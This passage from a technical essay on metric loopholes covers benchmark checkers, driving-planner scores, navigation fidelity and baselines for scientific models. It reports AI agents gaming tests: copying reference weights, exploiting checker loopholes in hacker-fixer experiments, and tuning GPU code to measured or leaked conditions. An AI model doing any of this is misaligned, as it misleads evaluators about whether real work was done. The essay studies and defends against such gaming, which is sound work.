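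Even with the best prompt, the agent gamed three runs in ten, and any of these would beat every honest run on speed. Changing the test would be more reliable than changing the prompt. The evaluators could run the submitted script on a separate machine with new training data, then compare its weights with those the original script produces from the same data. The agent couldn't copy the original script's weights, because they would not exist until it had finished.

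An error of exactly zero is more suspicious than a small one, because a genuine speed-up usually changes the order of some calculations, and rounding alone then makes the weights differ slightly. But a program could add a little noise to the copied weights, so checking for zero error catches only the simplest copying.

### Computing the score elsewhere

All these cases become harder to repeat if the code under test is isolated from the measurement. The evaluator can run that code in a separate process or on another machine, where it can't access the reference files, the scoring code or the clock that times it. The evaluator should accept only the code's output and count a missing or malformed output as a failure.

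For the heater, the target temperatures can't be secret, because the model needs them to plan. The checker should therefore accept heating powers or controller code, but never temperatures that the submitted program has calculated. The simulator runs separately and produces the temperatures. The evaluator can still keep the test conditions secret, such as the starting temperature, the room temperature and small changes to the target.

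Changing the inputs also exposes overfitting. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method of tiling square grids of any size, but scored the method only on sizes that were perfect squares, such as 36. The resulting method found the best tiling for every perfect square they tested, but its results on other sizes were uneven.

Bérczi varied the inputs more strictly. In problems about graphs and similar structures, relabelling the parts should make no difference, so the checker randomly relabels each test case several times and typically counts the worst result, or one close to it. An average would let a candidate offset a failure under one labelling with successes under others.

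Bérczi also kept the scoring program separate from the part that AlphaEvolve could rewrite. Each problem took about ten runs, each lasting from a few hours to two days, and there was time between runs to close loopholes and improve the tests. Changing the scoring program changes what the experiment measures, so old scores can't be compared with new ones until someone rechecks the earlier candidates.

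### Attacking the checker before using it

Evaluators can look for loopholes before starting a search or training run. Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to pass tests without doing the work, in 1,968 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. The models saw only the task descriptions, not the checkers, and succeeded in 323 tasks, or 16%. These figures don't measure how often models exploit loopholes unprompted. Many of the 323 tasks had several independent loopholes, so blocking the first one would not have made them safe.

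To repair such checkers, Zhong and colleagues use three agents in a loop. A hacker tries to pass the test dishonestly, a fixer changes the checker to block the successful attack, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The program keeps the change only if the solver still passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the checker's code, so it is a stronger attacker than the models the checker will face later. In the task with the slowed reference, agents that could read the code found the trick twice, while none of the 49 attempts without access to the code found it.

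Fixers also share general repairs between tasks. The final checker for one KernelBench task contained code from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, then attacked the repaired checkers with stronger models. Some attacks came with a description of a publicly known loophole, and others had no hints. The share of successful attacks changed as follows:

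| Benchmark and attack | Attacker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known loopholes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, known loopholes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, no hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

The tasks in this part of KernelBench all use the same checker, so each repair helps all of them. Terminal Bench tasks have different checkers and share only some standard code, which probably explains much of the difference. A laboratory that tests many controllers in one simulator is closer to KernelBench. Even there, a 0% attack success rate covers only the attacks that someone tried. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because that rate would produce 100 failures about 5% of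 the time.

The repairs can also block legitimate solutions. For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a single known solution to save time. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code, and the loop didn't reveal the mistake because the known solution didn't load code that way. A heater checker tested with only one good controller could have the same problem, for example by rejecting every controller that switches the power more often than that one.

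## Testing whether a matched path reaches the goal: driving and navigation

A small error may not mean that the system works, even if nobody can tamper with the checker. Self-driving cars are a good test of this because researchers can compare a planner's path with a recording of a human driver and also let the same planner drive in a simulator. Some planners are now language models that write a path as a list of positions.

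### Displacement error

Driving researchers mostly compare positions at equal times. If $p_t$ is the predicted position at moment $t$, $r_t$ is the recorded one and there are $T$ moments, the two standard measures are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - r_t\rVert \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert p_T - r_T\rVert$$

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean absolute error applied to positions on the ground. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the predicted and actual positions at the last time step.

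Two planned paths can both have an average displacement error (ADE) and a final displacement error (FDE) of 0.5 m but differ in how dangerous they are. At 50 km/h, a path that runs 0.5 m ahead of the recording reaches each point about 0.04 seconds early, which does no harm in an empty lane. But if the recorded driver had moved over to pass a parked van, so that the wheels touched the lane line, a path 0.5 m further over would put the car half a metre into the next lane, possibly in front of oncoming traffic.

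FDE is useful when the error grows over time. A path that is exact for four seconds and 2.5 m off at the fifth also has an ADE of 0.5 m, but its FDE is 2.5 m. Neither measure depends on where the road boundary or other road users are. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) therefore also reports how often the car's outline, placed along the predicted path, overlaps another road user or the road boundary.

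When a model proposes several paths, researchers often report the smallest ADE among them. *DriveFoundry* (2026) reports the smallest ADE among six candidates alongside the ADE of the path the model would drive. The smallest ADE shows whether the model considered the right manoeuvre, but finding that candidate requires the recording, which a car on the road doesn't have.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

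An open-loop test gives the planner the camera images and speeds from one moment of a recorded drive. The planner predicts the next few seconds, and the checker compares the prediction with what the driver did. The test then moves on to another recorded moment without using the prediction to move the car.

In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the planned path for a fraction of a second. The simulator then produces the view from the car's new position, and the planner plans again from there, so its mistakes affect the situations it has to handle next.

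Suppose two planners drift left by 0.1 m per second when they start from the middle of the lane. An open-loop test starts every prediction from the recorded position, so both planners' errors grow from 0.1 m after one second to 0.5 m after five, and both have an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.3 m. In closed loop, the first planner doesn't correct for its position in the lane, so it is 3 m off after 30 seconds. The second steers back each second by a fifth of its current offset, so its offset settles at 0.5 m, where the correction cancels the drift. The open-loop test can't distinguish them because it never starts with the car off-centre.

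Rare mistakes can build up in the same way. Suppose a planner makes a serious mistake in one step out of 1,000 and can't recover, because its training contained only good driving. On 100 recorded moments, it gets an average of 0.1 steps wrong. In a simulated drive of 100 steps, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, so the average rises to 4.9. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the average, to 19.

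Many tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop. In the simulator challenge that *Lao Siji* (2026) entered, the planner's car moves freely, but the other cars replay their recorded motion and can't react to it. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, takes a single four-second plan and runs it through a model of the vehicle, also with replayed traffic. Some papers call NAVSIM open-loop and others call it closed-loop, so readers have to check what the planner's actions could change in each test.

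### The nuScenes episode

In 2023, researchers tested several driving planners on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. The leading planners used cameras to detect vehicles, map the road and predict traffic. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a network that received no images and had only about 283,000 parameters. Its input was 21 numbers describing the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

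The average distance between the path predicted by Zhai and colleagues' network and the recorded path was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 1.03 m for UniAD, two leading camera-based planners. The network had an error of 0.97 m when it received only past positions. Adding acceleration reduced this to 0.49 m, then adding speed reduced it to 0.35 m, and adding the command reduced it to 0.29 m. The command revealed part of the recorded path, because it depended on whether the car would move more than 2 m sideways in the next three seconds. Zhai and colleagues called their network an impractical toy that could not drive on a real road.

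They also found that the usual collision check, which divided the road into half-metre squares, falsely reported collisions in about 2% of the recorded human drives. The small network's collision rate was 0.19% against VAD's 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the comparison with one scoring program for every method. They removed past positions from the small network's input and added a third measure, the share of paths that cross the edge of the road:

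| Planner | Distance (m) | Collisions | Crossed road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, same model given blank images | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |
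| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |

Driving straight at the current speed gave a smaller distance than either camera-only planner did, although it ran off the road far more often. Blank images stopped VAD from detecting any objects but raised its distance by only 0.09 m. Halving the speed given to VAD raised its distance to 3.19 m.

One reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where the car's present motion predicts the next three seconds well. Turns made up only 13% of the test scenes. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to map the road as well, its average distance from the recorded path worsened from 0.55 to 0.96 m, but it crossed the road edge less often (2.60%, down from 4.26%) and collided less often in turns (0.78%, down from 2.25%). Choosing between the two versions by distance would therefore have favored the one that collided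 more in turns.

The other two measures, collision rate and road-edge crossing rate, had faults too. UniAD includes an extra step that bends each path away from other vehicles, which lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of crossing the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. A planner can also score well on the road-edge measure by barely moving. When VAD received a speed of zero, it planned to stay almost where it was and crossed the edge in only 1.23% of cases, less often than any planner in the table.

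### Copying past motion

In a recording, the car's motion already reflects what the human driver saw. If the driver has started to brake for a pedestrian, a planner can infer from the falling speed that it should keep braking, even if it can't detect the pedestrian. In closed loop, where the planner controls the car, no human has started to brake, so a planner that relies on this signal keeps driving.

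A car waiting at a traffic light shows the opposite failure. Suppose it waits for 30 seconds and the recording has ten readings a second. For the first 250 readings, the correct five-second path is to stay put, and the best clue is that the car has been standing still. A planner that learns to continue its past motion gets all 250 right. But in closed loop it stays stopped when the light turns green, and each second it stands still adds to the history from which it predicts that it should stay stopped.

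Language models have this problem too. In *DriveMA*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show an early version of their model at a green light after the car had barely moved for some time. The model wrote that it would accelerate but planned a path along which the car would hardly move, so checking only the stated decision would have missed the fault.

Hiding the past motion during training is a partial remedy. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) removed it from the first stage of training so that the model had to learn from the images, then put it back for the second stage.

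### Language models that write waypoints

Poutine is a three-billion-parameter language model that also accepts images. It writes a path as text, giving the car's expected position at each of the next five seconds, and a program fits a smooth curve through these points. Rowe and colleagues chose five points instead of the 20 in the recording because each position the model writes depends on the ones before it, so errors can build up even within a single answer. The model also learned to list important objects and explain its decision before giving the path, but writing this out didn't improve its score.

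Such models first learn to reproduce recorded paths. RL can then reward them for whole paths instead of single digits. The simplest reward is closeness to the recording, which AutoVLA, another driving model, measured with ADE. But the recording contains only one of several acceptable paths. If the human driver waited behind a stopped bus and the model plans to pass the bus safely, the model earns less reward than if it had planned to wait.

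*Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) observes that RL makes a model's predictions more alike, which raises the average displacement error (ADE) when the model has misjudged what the driver intends.

### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, published a measure that accepts more than one good path. Its data set contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as construction zones or animals on the road. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), trained raters choose three possible five-second paths for a scene and score them from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points, and raters deduct two for faults in safety, legality or reaction time and one for unnecessary braking or slow progress.

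The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a model's path with each of the three at three and five seconds. If a rated path has a score of $s$, the model earns

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)}, \qquad m = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{\tau_{\text{long}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{long}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the errors along and across the direction of travel, and the two $\tau$ values are the tolerances. At three seconds the tolerances are 4 m along and 1 m across, and at five seconds they are 7.2 m and 1.8 m. These apply if the rated path starts at 11 m/s or more. Below 1.4 m/s they are half as large, and between the two speeds they increase linearly. The scoring program takes the best result among the three rated paths, averages the results at the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4.

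The model gets the full rating if its path is within the tolerance, and the score falls steeply beyond that. For a path rated 10, an error 20% beyond the tolerance at both times earns 6.3, and one 40% beyond earns the minimum of 4, the same score as turning the wrong way.

The tolerances are large compared with the width of a lane. If the best-rated path keeps a 2 m wide car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, a model can still get full marks with a path that is 1.8 m to the side after five seconds, which puts the car more than a metre into the next lane. Or suppose the best-rated path brakes from 11 m/s and stops 3 m behind a lorry. A plan that ends 5 m further on, inside the lorry, also gets full marks if it was within 4 m of the best-rated path at the three-second check. RFS therefore gives the same score to both half-metre errors from the earlier example. It improves on ADE by recognising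 several acceptable manoeuvres, but it doesn't check whether the exact path is safe.

The recorded speeds that a model receives may also hint at the right manoeuvre, because Waymo's raters pick a moment when the car has already begun to react. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), adds that such ratings depend on the instructions given to raters and that a model trained on a score may overfit to that score's thresholds.

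### Models trained on the Rater Feedback Score

Poutine's final training stage used RFS as its reward, on only 479 rated scenes. This raised its score on Waymo's hidden test from 7.91 to 7.99, and it came first in the company's 2025 challenge. Later models have gone slightly higher. The errors below are ADE over five seconds on the same test:

| Model | Training signal after or alongside imitation | RFS | ADE (m) |
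|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | RL on ADE | 7.56 | 2.96 |
| FROST-Drive | none | 7.86 | 3.57 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | RL on RFS, other driving scores and displacement | 7.91 | 2.67 |
| Poutine | RL on RFS | 7.99 | 2.74 |
| DriveMA (4B) | RL on RFS and agreement with stated decisions | 8.08 | 2.67 |
| GGDriver | learned ranking of candidates by RFS | 8.11 | 2.68 |

Xu and colleagues attribute much of Poutine's advantage over AutoVLA to its reward. But AutoVLA, which was trained to reduce ADE, also has a worse ADE than Poutine. The two models learned from different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward. FROST-Drive is clearer evidence that the measures differ, because it has a better RFS than AutoVLA but a much larger displacement error. Across 19 entries to the challenge, Xu and colleagues found only a mild association between the two measures.

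*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a planner without a language model, has the top score. It generates 64 candidate paths and ranks each one using the parts of the camera images that the path passes through. Its lead over DriveMA is 0.03 points, too small to show that either drives better.

A score on the scenes used for RL can mislead far more. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports results before and after RL, both on the 479 scenes that supplied the rewards and on the hidden test:

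| Scenes | RFS before | RFS after | ADE before (m) | ADE after (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for RL | 7.95 | 8.45 | 2.31 | 1.27 |
| Hidden test | 7.78 | 7.91 | 2.65 | 2.67 |

In the first set of scenes, the trained model scores higher than the path the car actually took, which scores 8.13, so the model appears to drive better than the recorded driver. On the hidden test, the RFS gain is only a quarter as large and ADE doesn't improve. The Qwen team warns that the higher score isn't evidence of better-than-human driving.

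RL on RFS can also make a model's path less likely to match its stated decision. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, it raised RFS from 7.89 to 8.01 but lowered the share of matching paths from 91.3% to 88.5%. Adding a reward for agreement between decision and path raised that share to 98.8% and RFS to 8.05.

### Closed-loop results in 2026

AlpaSim, a simulator from NVIDIA, reconstructs real scenes from recordings and produces new camera images when the car leaves the recorded path. The Qwen team ran six models in 916 of these scenes. The table adds each model's average displacement error over three seconds from a separate open-loop test. The last two columns give AlpaSim's score, which is based on the distance driven per incident:

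| Model | ADE (m) | Route progress | At-fault close encounters | Left the road | Score, at-fault incidents | Score, all incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.36 | 59% | 11% | 16% | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.41 | 67% | 6% | 17% | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Qwen-Drive before RL | 0.42 | 54% | 12% | 24% | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| SimWAM | 0.43 | 62% | 22% | 19% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-Drive after RL | 0.47 | 48% | 11% | 12% | 0.37 | 0.16 |
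| DriveWAM | 0.69 | 35% | 5% | 8% | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Alpamayo-1.5 matched recorded paths better than its predecessor, R1, but it had nearly twice as many at-fault close encounters and made less progress. RL slightly increased Qwen-Drive's displacement error but halved how often it left the road. The Qwen team describes the trained model as safer but more cautious.

DriveWAM's results show that a closed-loop score can have a loophole too. The model often stayed still or moved only briefly, so it caused few incidents and had the second-best at-fault score. Traffic behind it still had to deal with a stationary car, and when close encounters it didn't cause were also counted, it had one in 56% of the scenes.

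How well average displacement error (ADE) predicts the closed-loop result depends on which closed-loop score is used. For these six models, ranking by ADE agrees well with ranking by the score for all incidents (a rank correlation of 0.84) but hardly at all with ranking by the score for at-fault incidents (0.09). Six models are too few for a general conclusion, and either correlation could mislead if quoted without naming the score.

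Distance from the recorded path is much less meaningful once the planner controls the car. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* reports these distances for its closed-loop runs but doesn't treat higher or lower values as better. In *FlashDrive* (2026), a faster version of a driving model strayed up to 22.4 m from the recorded path, compared with 20.0 m for the original. However, its collision rate fell from 19% to 15% and its off-road rate from 41% to 32%. With 100 scenes, four fewer collisions could be chance, but the larger distance clearly didn't indicate worse driving.

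Planners that score high on open-loop tests still often do worse than others on closed-loop tests. GGDriver, the leader on RFS, scored 72.2 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in a simulator. SparseDriveV2 had already reached 89.2. Bench2Drive has two scoring protocols that can shift a result by about eight points, which is too little to explain the 17-point gap.

### How well open-loop scores predict driving

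Open-loop tests need only recorded data and give the same result every time, whereas closed-loop tests can take hours per model and vary from run to run. Li and colleagues note that recordings also avoid the differences between a simulator and a real road, and contain complex traffic that is hard to simulate. Waymo used an open-loop test for its rare scenes because simulating realistic camera images took too many resources.

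The evidence suggests that some open-loop measures predict closed-loop driving better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners evaluated with both open-loop and closed-loop tests. For seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and Bench2Drive's driving score. Recalculating it from the seven pairs they list gives −0.14. Either correlation is too weak to be useful. Without the planner with by far the largest error, the correlation is +0.37, which would mean that planners closer to the recording tended to drive worse.

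NAVSIM's score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. It doesn't measure distance from the recording:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC is zero after an at-fault collision with a vehicle or person, and DAC is zero if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap, C measures comfort and EP measures progress. This is the structure recommended earlier for heaters and rockets, with limits on unacceptable outcomes and a weighted sum for the rest.

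With only eight planners, the margin of error is wide, and the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.5. Newer planners also tend to be better on every test, which raises any correlation between two tests. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, while collision avoidance had only 0.45, partly because all eight planners already avoided collisions in at least about 98% of cases. SafeDrive had the best collision, road-keeping and time-gap figures of the eight but came only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises.

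Bench2Drive's score also reflects a judgement about how much a collision should count against an unfinished route. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, so a car that finishes the route after one such collision scores 50, which is higher than the 40 given to a car that stops safely after 40% of the route.

Open-loop tests are more reliable for comparing versions of the same planner than for comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell as one type of model grew, but this relationship did not hold across different types. Engineers can therefore use open-loop tests, which take less compute, to reject weak versions during development, and save closed-loop runs for the remaining versions and for comparing designs. Selecting strongly for the open-loop score would weaken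 the relationship even within one type of model, as it would with any proxy.

### Reaching the goal by the wrong route

Robots that follow spoken or written directions raise the reverse problem, because a test can reward reaching the goal while ignoring the path. In Room-to-Room, a benchmark from 2018, a program received directions through a photographed building, such as "walk past the kitchen and stop at the bedroom door". An attempt counted as a success if it ended within 3 m of the goal, whatever route it took. The instructed route was always the shortest one, so a program that ignored the directions but found the goal could appear to have followed them. A later version, Room-for-Room, joined routes together so that the instructed route was often not the shortest.

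Suppose the directions lead around three sides of an open 8 m by 8 m hall, but the program walks straight along the fourth side to the goal. It succeeds under the 3 m rule. A common refinement multiplies success by the shortest possible distance divided by the distance walked. The shortcut then scores 1, while a program that follows the directions exactly scores 8/24, or about 0.33.

Path-fidelity scores were the answer to this. One of them, normalised dynamic time warping, lines up the two routes with the DTW method described earlier and converts the remaining distance into a score between 0 and 1:

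$$\text{nDTW} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}(y,r)}{3\,N_r}\right)$$

Here $N_r$ is the number of points on the instructed route and 3 is the success distance in metres. With a point every 4 m, the instructed route through the hall has seven points. The shortcut has a DTW distance of 32 m and scores 0.22, while following the directions exactly scores 1. A program that follows the route but stops 4 m before the end scores 0.83, even though it hasn't reached the goal. A stricter version therefore gives zero to any attempt that doesn't end within 3 m of the goal.

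Fidelity scores suit tasks where the route is part of the request. If someone only wants a parcel delivered, these scores penalise a sensible detour around a blocked corridor.

*Language2Drive* (2026) tests whether a driving model follows instructions without comparing its path to a reference route. It gives the model the same images and past motion twice and changes only the instruction, for example from stopping to driving on. The test uses 441 such pairs, built from Waymo's rated scenes. A planner that only continues its past motion gives the same path both times, so it can satisfy at most one of the two instructions.

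## Judging what a small error shows

The label "within tolerance" means only that one metric was small on one test. Six checks can show how much that small error means. They are listed below, starting with one that needs only the reference and the checker and ending with one that needs the code. A result that fails a check may still be useful if its user knows which conditions it depends on.

### Trivial baselines

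The easiest check is to score the baselines suggested earlier for setting a tolerance, such as repeating the last known value. If one of them also passes or comes close to the reported score, the result shows little.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a neural network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet goes next. On new systems its R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, was above 0.9999. But planets move little between readings, so repeating each planet's last position already explains about 99.8% of the variation around its average position. The network's mean squared error is still about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

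General-purpose forecasting models, which train on huge collections of measurements, do less well. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) compared six of them with a program that only copies. The program finds the earlier stretch of the record most similar to the last few readings and repeats whatever followed it. If a record ends in 2, 5, 3 and the same three values once came before an 8, the program predicts 8. On 135 chaotic systems, with 512 past readings each, copying had a lower error than all six models and needed about a millionth of the computation of Chronos, one of the strongest.

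They also tried four more complex systems. These are the mean absolute errors over 50 steps:

| Data | Copying | Best of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow (simulated) | 0.403 | 0.382 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.684 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Coupled oscillators (simulated) | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The result for heart recordings depends on the metric, because two of the models beat copying on squared error. Chronos also beat copying when the record was short, partly by continuing the latest trend.

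Copying improves as the record grows, because a longer record contains closer matches. With $L$ past readings, the error one step ahead falls roughly as

$$L^{-1/d}$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the set of states that the system visits. For $d = 2$, halving the error takes four times as many readings. Other researchers had found a power law of this kind in language models that forecast physical systems, so steady improvement with more data isn't evidence that a model has worked out the physics.

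Matching long-run statistics doesn't rule out copying either. The copied forecast repeats forever, which no chaotic system does, yet it reproduced the strength of each frequency better than the two best models did. A statistical target for a chaotic system therefore also needs copying as a baseline. Zhang and Gilpin recommend tasks that copying can't solve, such as inferring a quantity missing from the record or predicting behaviour after the system's settings change.

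### Unseen references and starting states

The next check is to run the output on targets and starting states that the search did not use. The output fails if its error rises greatly or its score drops back to the baseline.

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) measured how often this happens. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote GPU programs for 22 tasks, ten of them from the scientific-computing suite *Metal-Sci* (2026). In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model revised the program, and the search kept the revision if it ran faster under the measured conditions. Gallego then ran the winning program once under a condition the search had never measured, such as a new problem size or a different spread of input data.

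The search produced 53 programs at least 5% faster than the original, and 16 of them (30%) did not carry their gain over to the new condition. Some examples, with speeds relative to the original program:

| Program | Measured conditions | New condition | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic sum, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | fast route only for the measured setting |
| Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | fast route only for measured sizes |
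| Binary multiplication, Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | overloaded the chip's fast memory in another mode |
| Lookup proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | wrong answer | wrong constant in code the search never ran |
| Sorting into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | assumed evenly spread data |

Nine of the 16 had tuned the program to the measured conditions, two gave wrong answers elsewhere, and three used a strategy that suited only the measured data. The other two were harmless because the hardware was already at its limit under the new condition, so no program could have run faster. That leaves 14 real faults, or 26% of the wins, though nobody had asked the models to exploit the test. The rate is rough because Gallego used one chip and one search per model and task.

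Testing under new conditions works only if the model can't guess them. Three of the task descriptions accidentally named the held-out condition, and four winning programs contained a special code path for it. They passed, so the 30% includes them as successes. When Gallego removed the hints and repeated the searches, those code paths disappeared, and one program's speed under the held-out condition fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times. Unusual values are harder to guess. Two held-out grid sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed programs built for powers of two. For a controller tuned at a target of 5, a target of 3.7 is therefore a better test than 10.

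### A different time step or simulator

A controller can look good because of how the simulator calculates. The Euler method described earlier adds energy to a swinging mass. A common alternative, the backward Euler method, is more stable but removes energy. Each step of length $h$ divides the size of a swing by

$$\sqrt{1+(\omega h)^2}$$

where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second. Suppose a crane controller leaves its load swinging by 10% of the target distance, with no friction to stop it. With $\omega = 10$ and a step of 0.01 seconds, the simulated swing shrinks to 1.4% in four seconds and passes a ±2% band. With a step of 0.001 seconds, it shrinks only to 8.2% and fails. In reality, the load would still be swinging by 10%.

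The auditor should change the simulator's step while keeping the controller's update rate fixed, since changing both would make it unclear which one affected the error. A failure is any change in the error that is large compared with the tolerance.

Using a smaller step size can't reveal a wrong equation, so the next test is to use a simulator that someone else wrote, or to rerun the same one with its uncertain values varied within their plausible range. If two simulators give different results, both may be wrong, and only a measurement on the equipment can show whether either is right.

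### A quantity that nobody optimised

A search improves whatever the score measures, so a related quantity outside the score is more informative. For the resin heater, that quantity is the time spent at 79 °C or more. A result with a good score but a poor value for that quantity is a failure.

Vafa and colleagues, for example, trained their orbit model further on the size of the gravitational force in about 9,000 simulated systems of a sun and one planet, then had it predict the force in other systems. A second program searched for the formula that best described those predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five didn't depend on distance.

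One objection is that a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so the network couldn't have worked out the size of the force from positions alone. The researchers allowed for this by including two known force values from every test system, which left only the distance to vary. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The experiment shows that the network's extrapolations didn't follow Newton's law, but it doesn't show what the network computes when it predicts orbits.

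Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old models. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and most of the predictions were poor.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict accurately with a wrong model of the board. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same moves as the real one. Their training had never penalised errors that didn't change which moves were legal next.

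Control engineers face a similar problem when they infer people's goals from recorded movements. A common method assumes a type of goal, then adjusts the goal to minimize how far the recorded movement violates the conditions for an optimal one. *Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Dynamic Game Methods* (Karg, Kienzle and colleagues, 2024) shows that the size of this violation can't validate the assumed type of goal. If the assumption is wrong, the goal with the smallest violation may not be the one that best reproduces the movement. Engineers also have to simulate the movement that the inferred goal produces and compare its path with the recorded one.

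### Fitting the data and finding the equation

Equation discovery is the most direct way to compare a small error with a correct account of the physics. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave language models 239 problems that required finding the formula behind a table of data. In 111 of them, the answer is a physics equation rearranged into an unfamiliar form. In the rest, it is a known scientific equation with invented but plausible terms added, so a model can't recall the answer.

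A formula counts as a good fit if it is never off by more than 10% at any test point. To decide whether it is the right equation, GPT-4o compares its form with the true one and ignores the constants. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 94.6% of 130 problems. A search method called LLM-SR, using GPT-4o-mini, had these results:

| Problems | Good fit | Right equation |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged physics | 39.6% | 31.5% |
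| Chemistry, new terms | 52.8% | 11.1% |
| Biology, new terms | 29.2% | 16.7% |
| Physics, new terms | 36.4% | 9.9% |
| Materials, new terms | 88.3% | 20.2% |

So at least three quarters of the well-fitting formulas in materials science were wrong. The highest share of correct equations that any method found in 2025 was 31.5%, for rearranged physics. Methods that found more correct equations also had smaller errors on data outside the original range, so someone who doesn't know the true equation can partly check a formula by testing it on such data.

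Most of the progress since then has been in fitting. *InsightSR* (2026) fits 80.2% of the rearranged problems, up from an earlier best of 50.5%. *Coupled Harness–Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) counts a problem as solved when every test point is within a tolerance, so the equation may still be wrong. The share of problems fitted also depends heavily on the tolerance. In tests for *RISR* (2026), LLM-SR fitted 35.9% of the problems with new terms to within 1%, but 14.5% to within 0.1%.

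Published methods still rarely recover the equation. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports single-digit recovery percentages across the methods it tested. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (October 2026), the best method found between 10.3% and 12.7% of the equations with new terms. The papers used different models to judge the answers, so small differences between their results mean little. The October figures come from Qwen and GPT-OSS models, and the leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

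A good fit may not require scientific knowledge. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) reports that a fixed library of mathematical terms, chosen without regard to their meaning, reaches a large fraction of the problems that contain new terms.

### When prediction is enough

The orbit network is a success for the many users who need accurate predictions but not the right equation. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly decades before Newton explained them, and someone pointing a telescope needs only the position.

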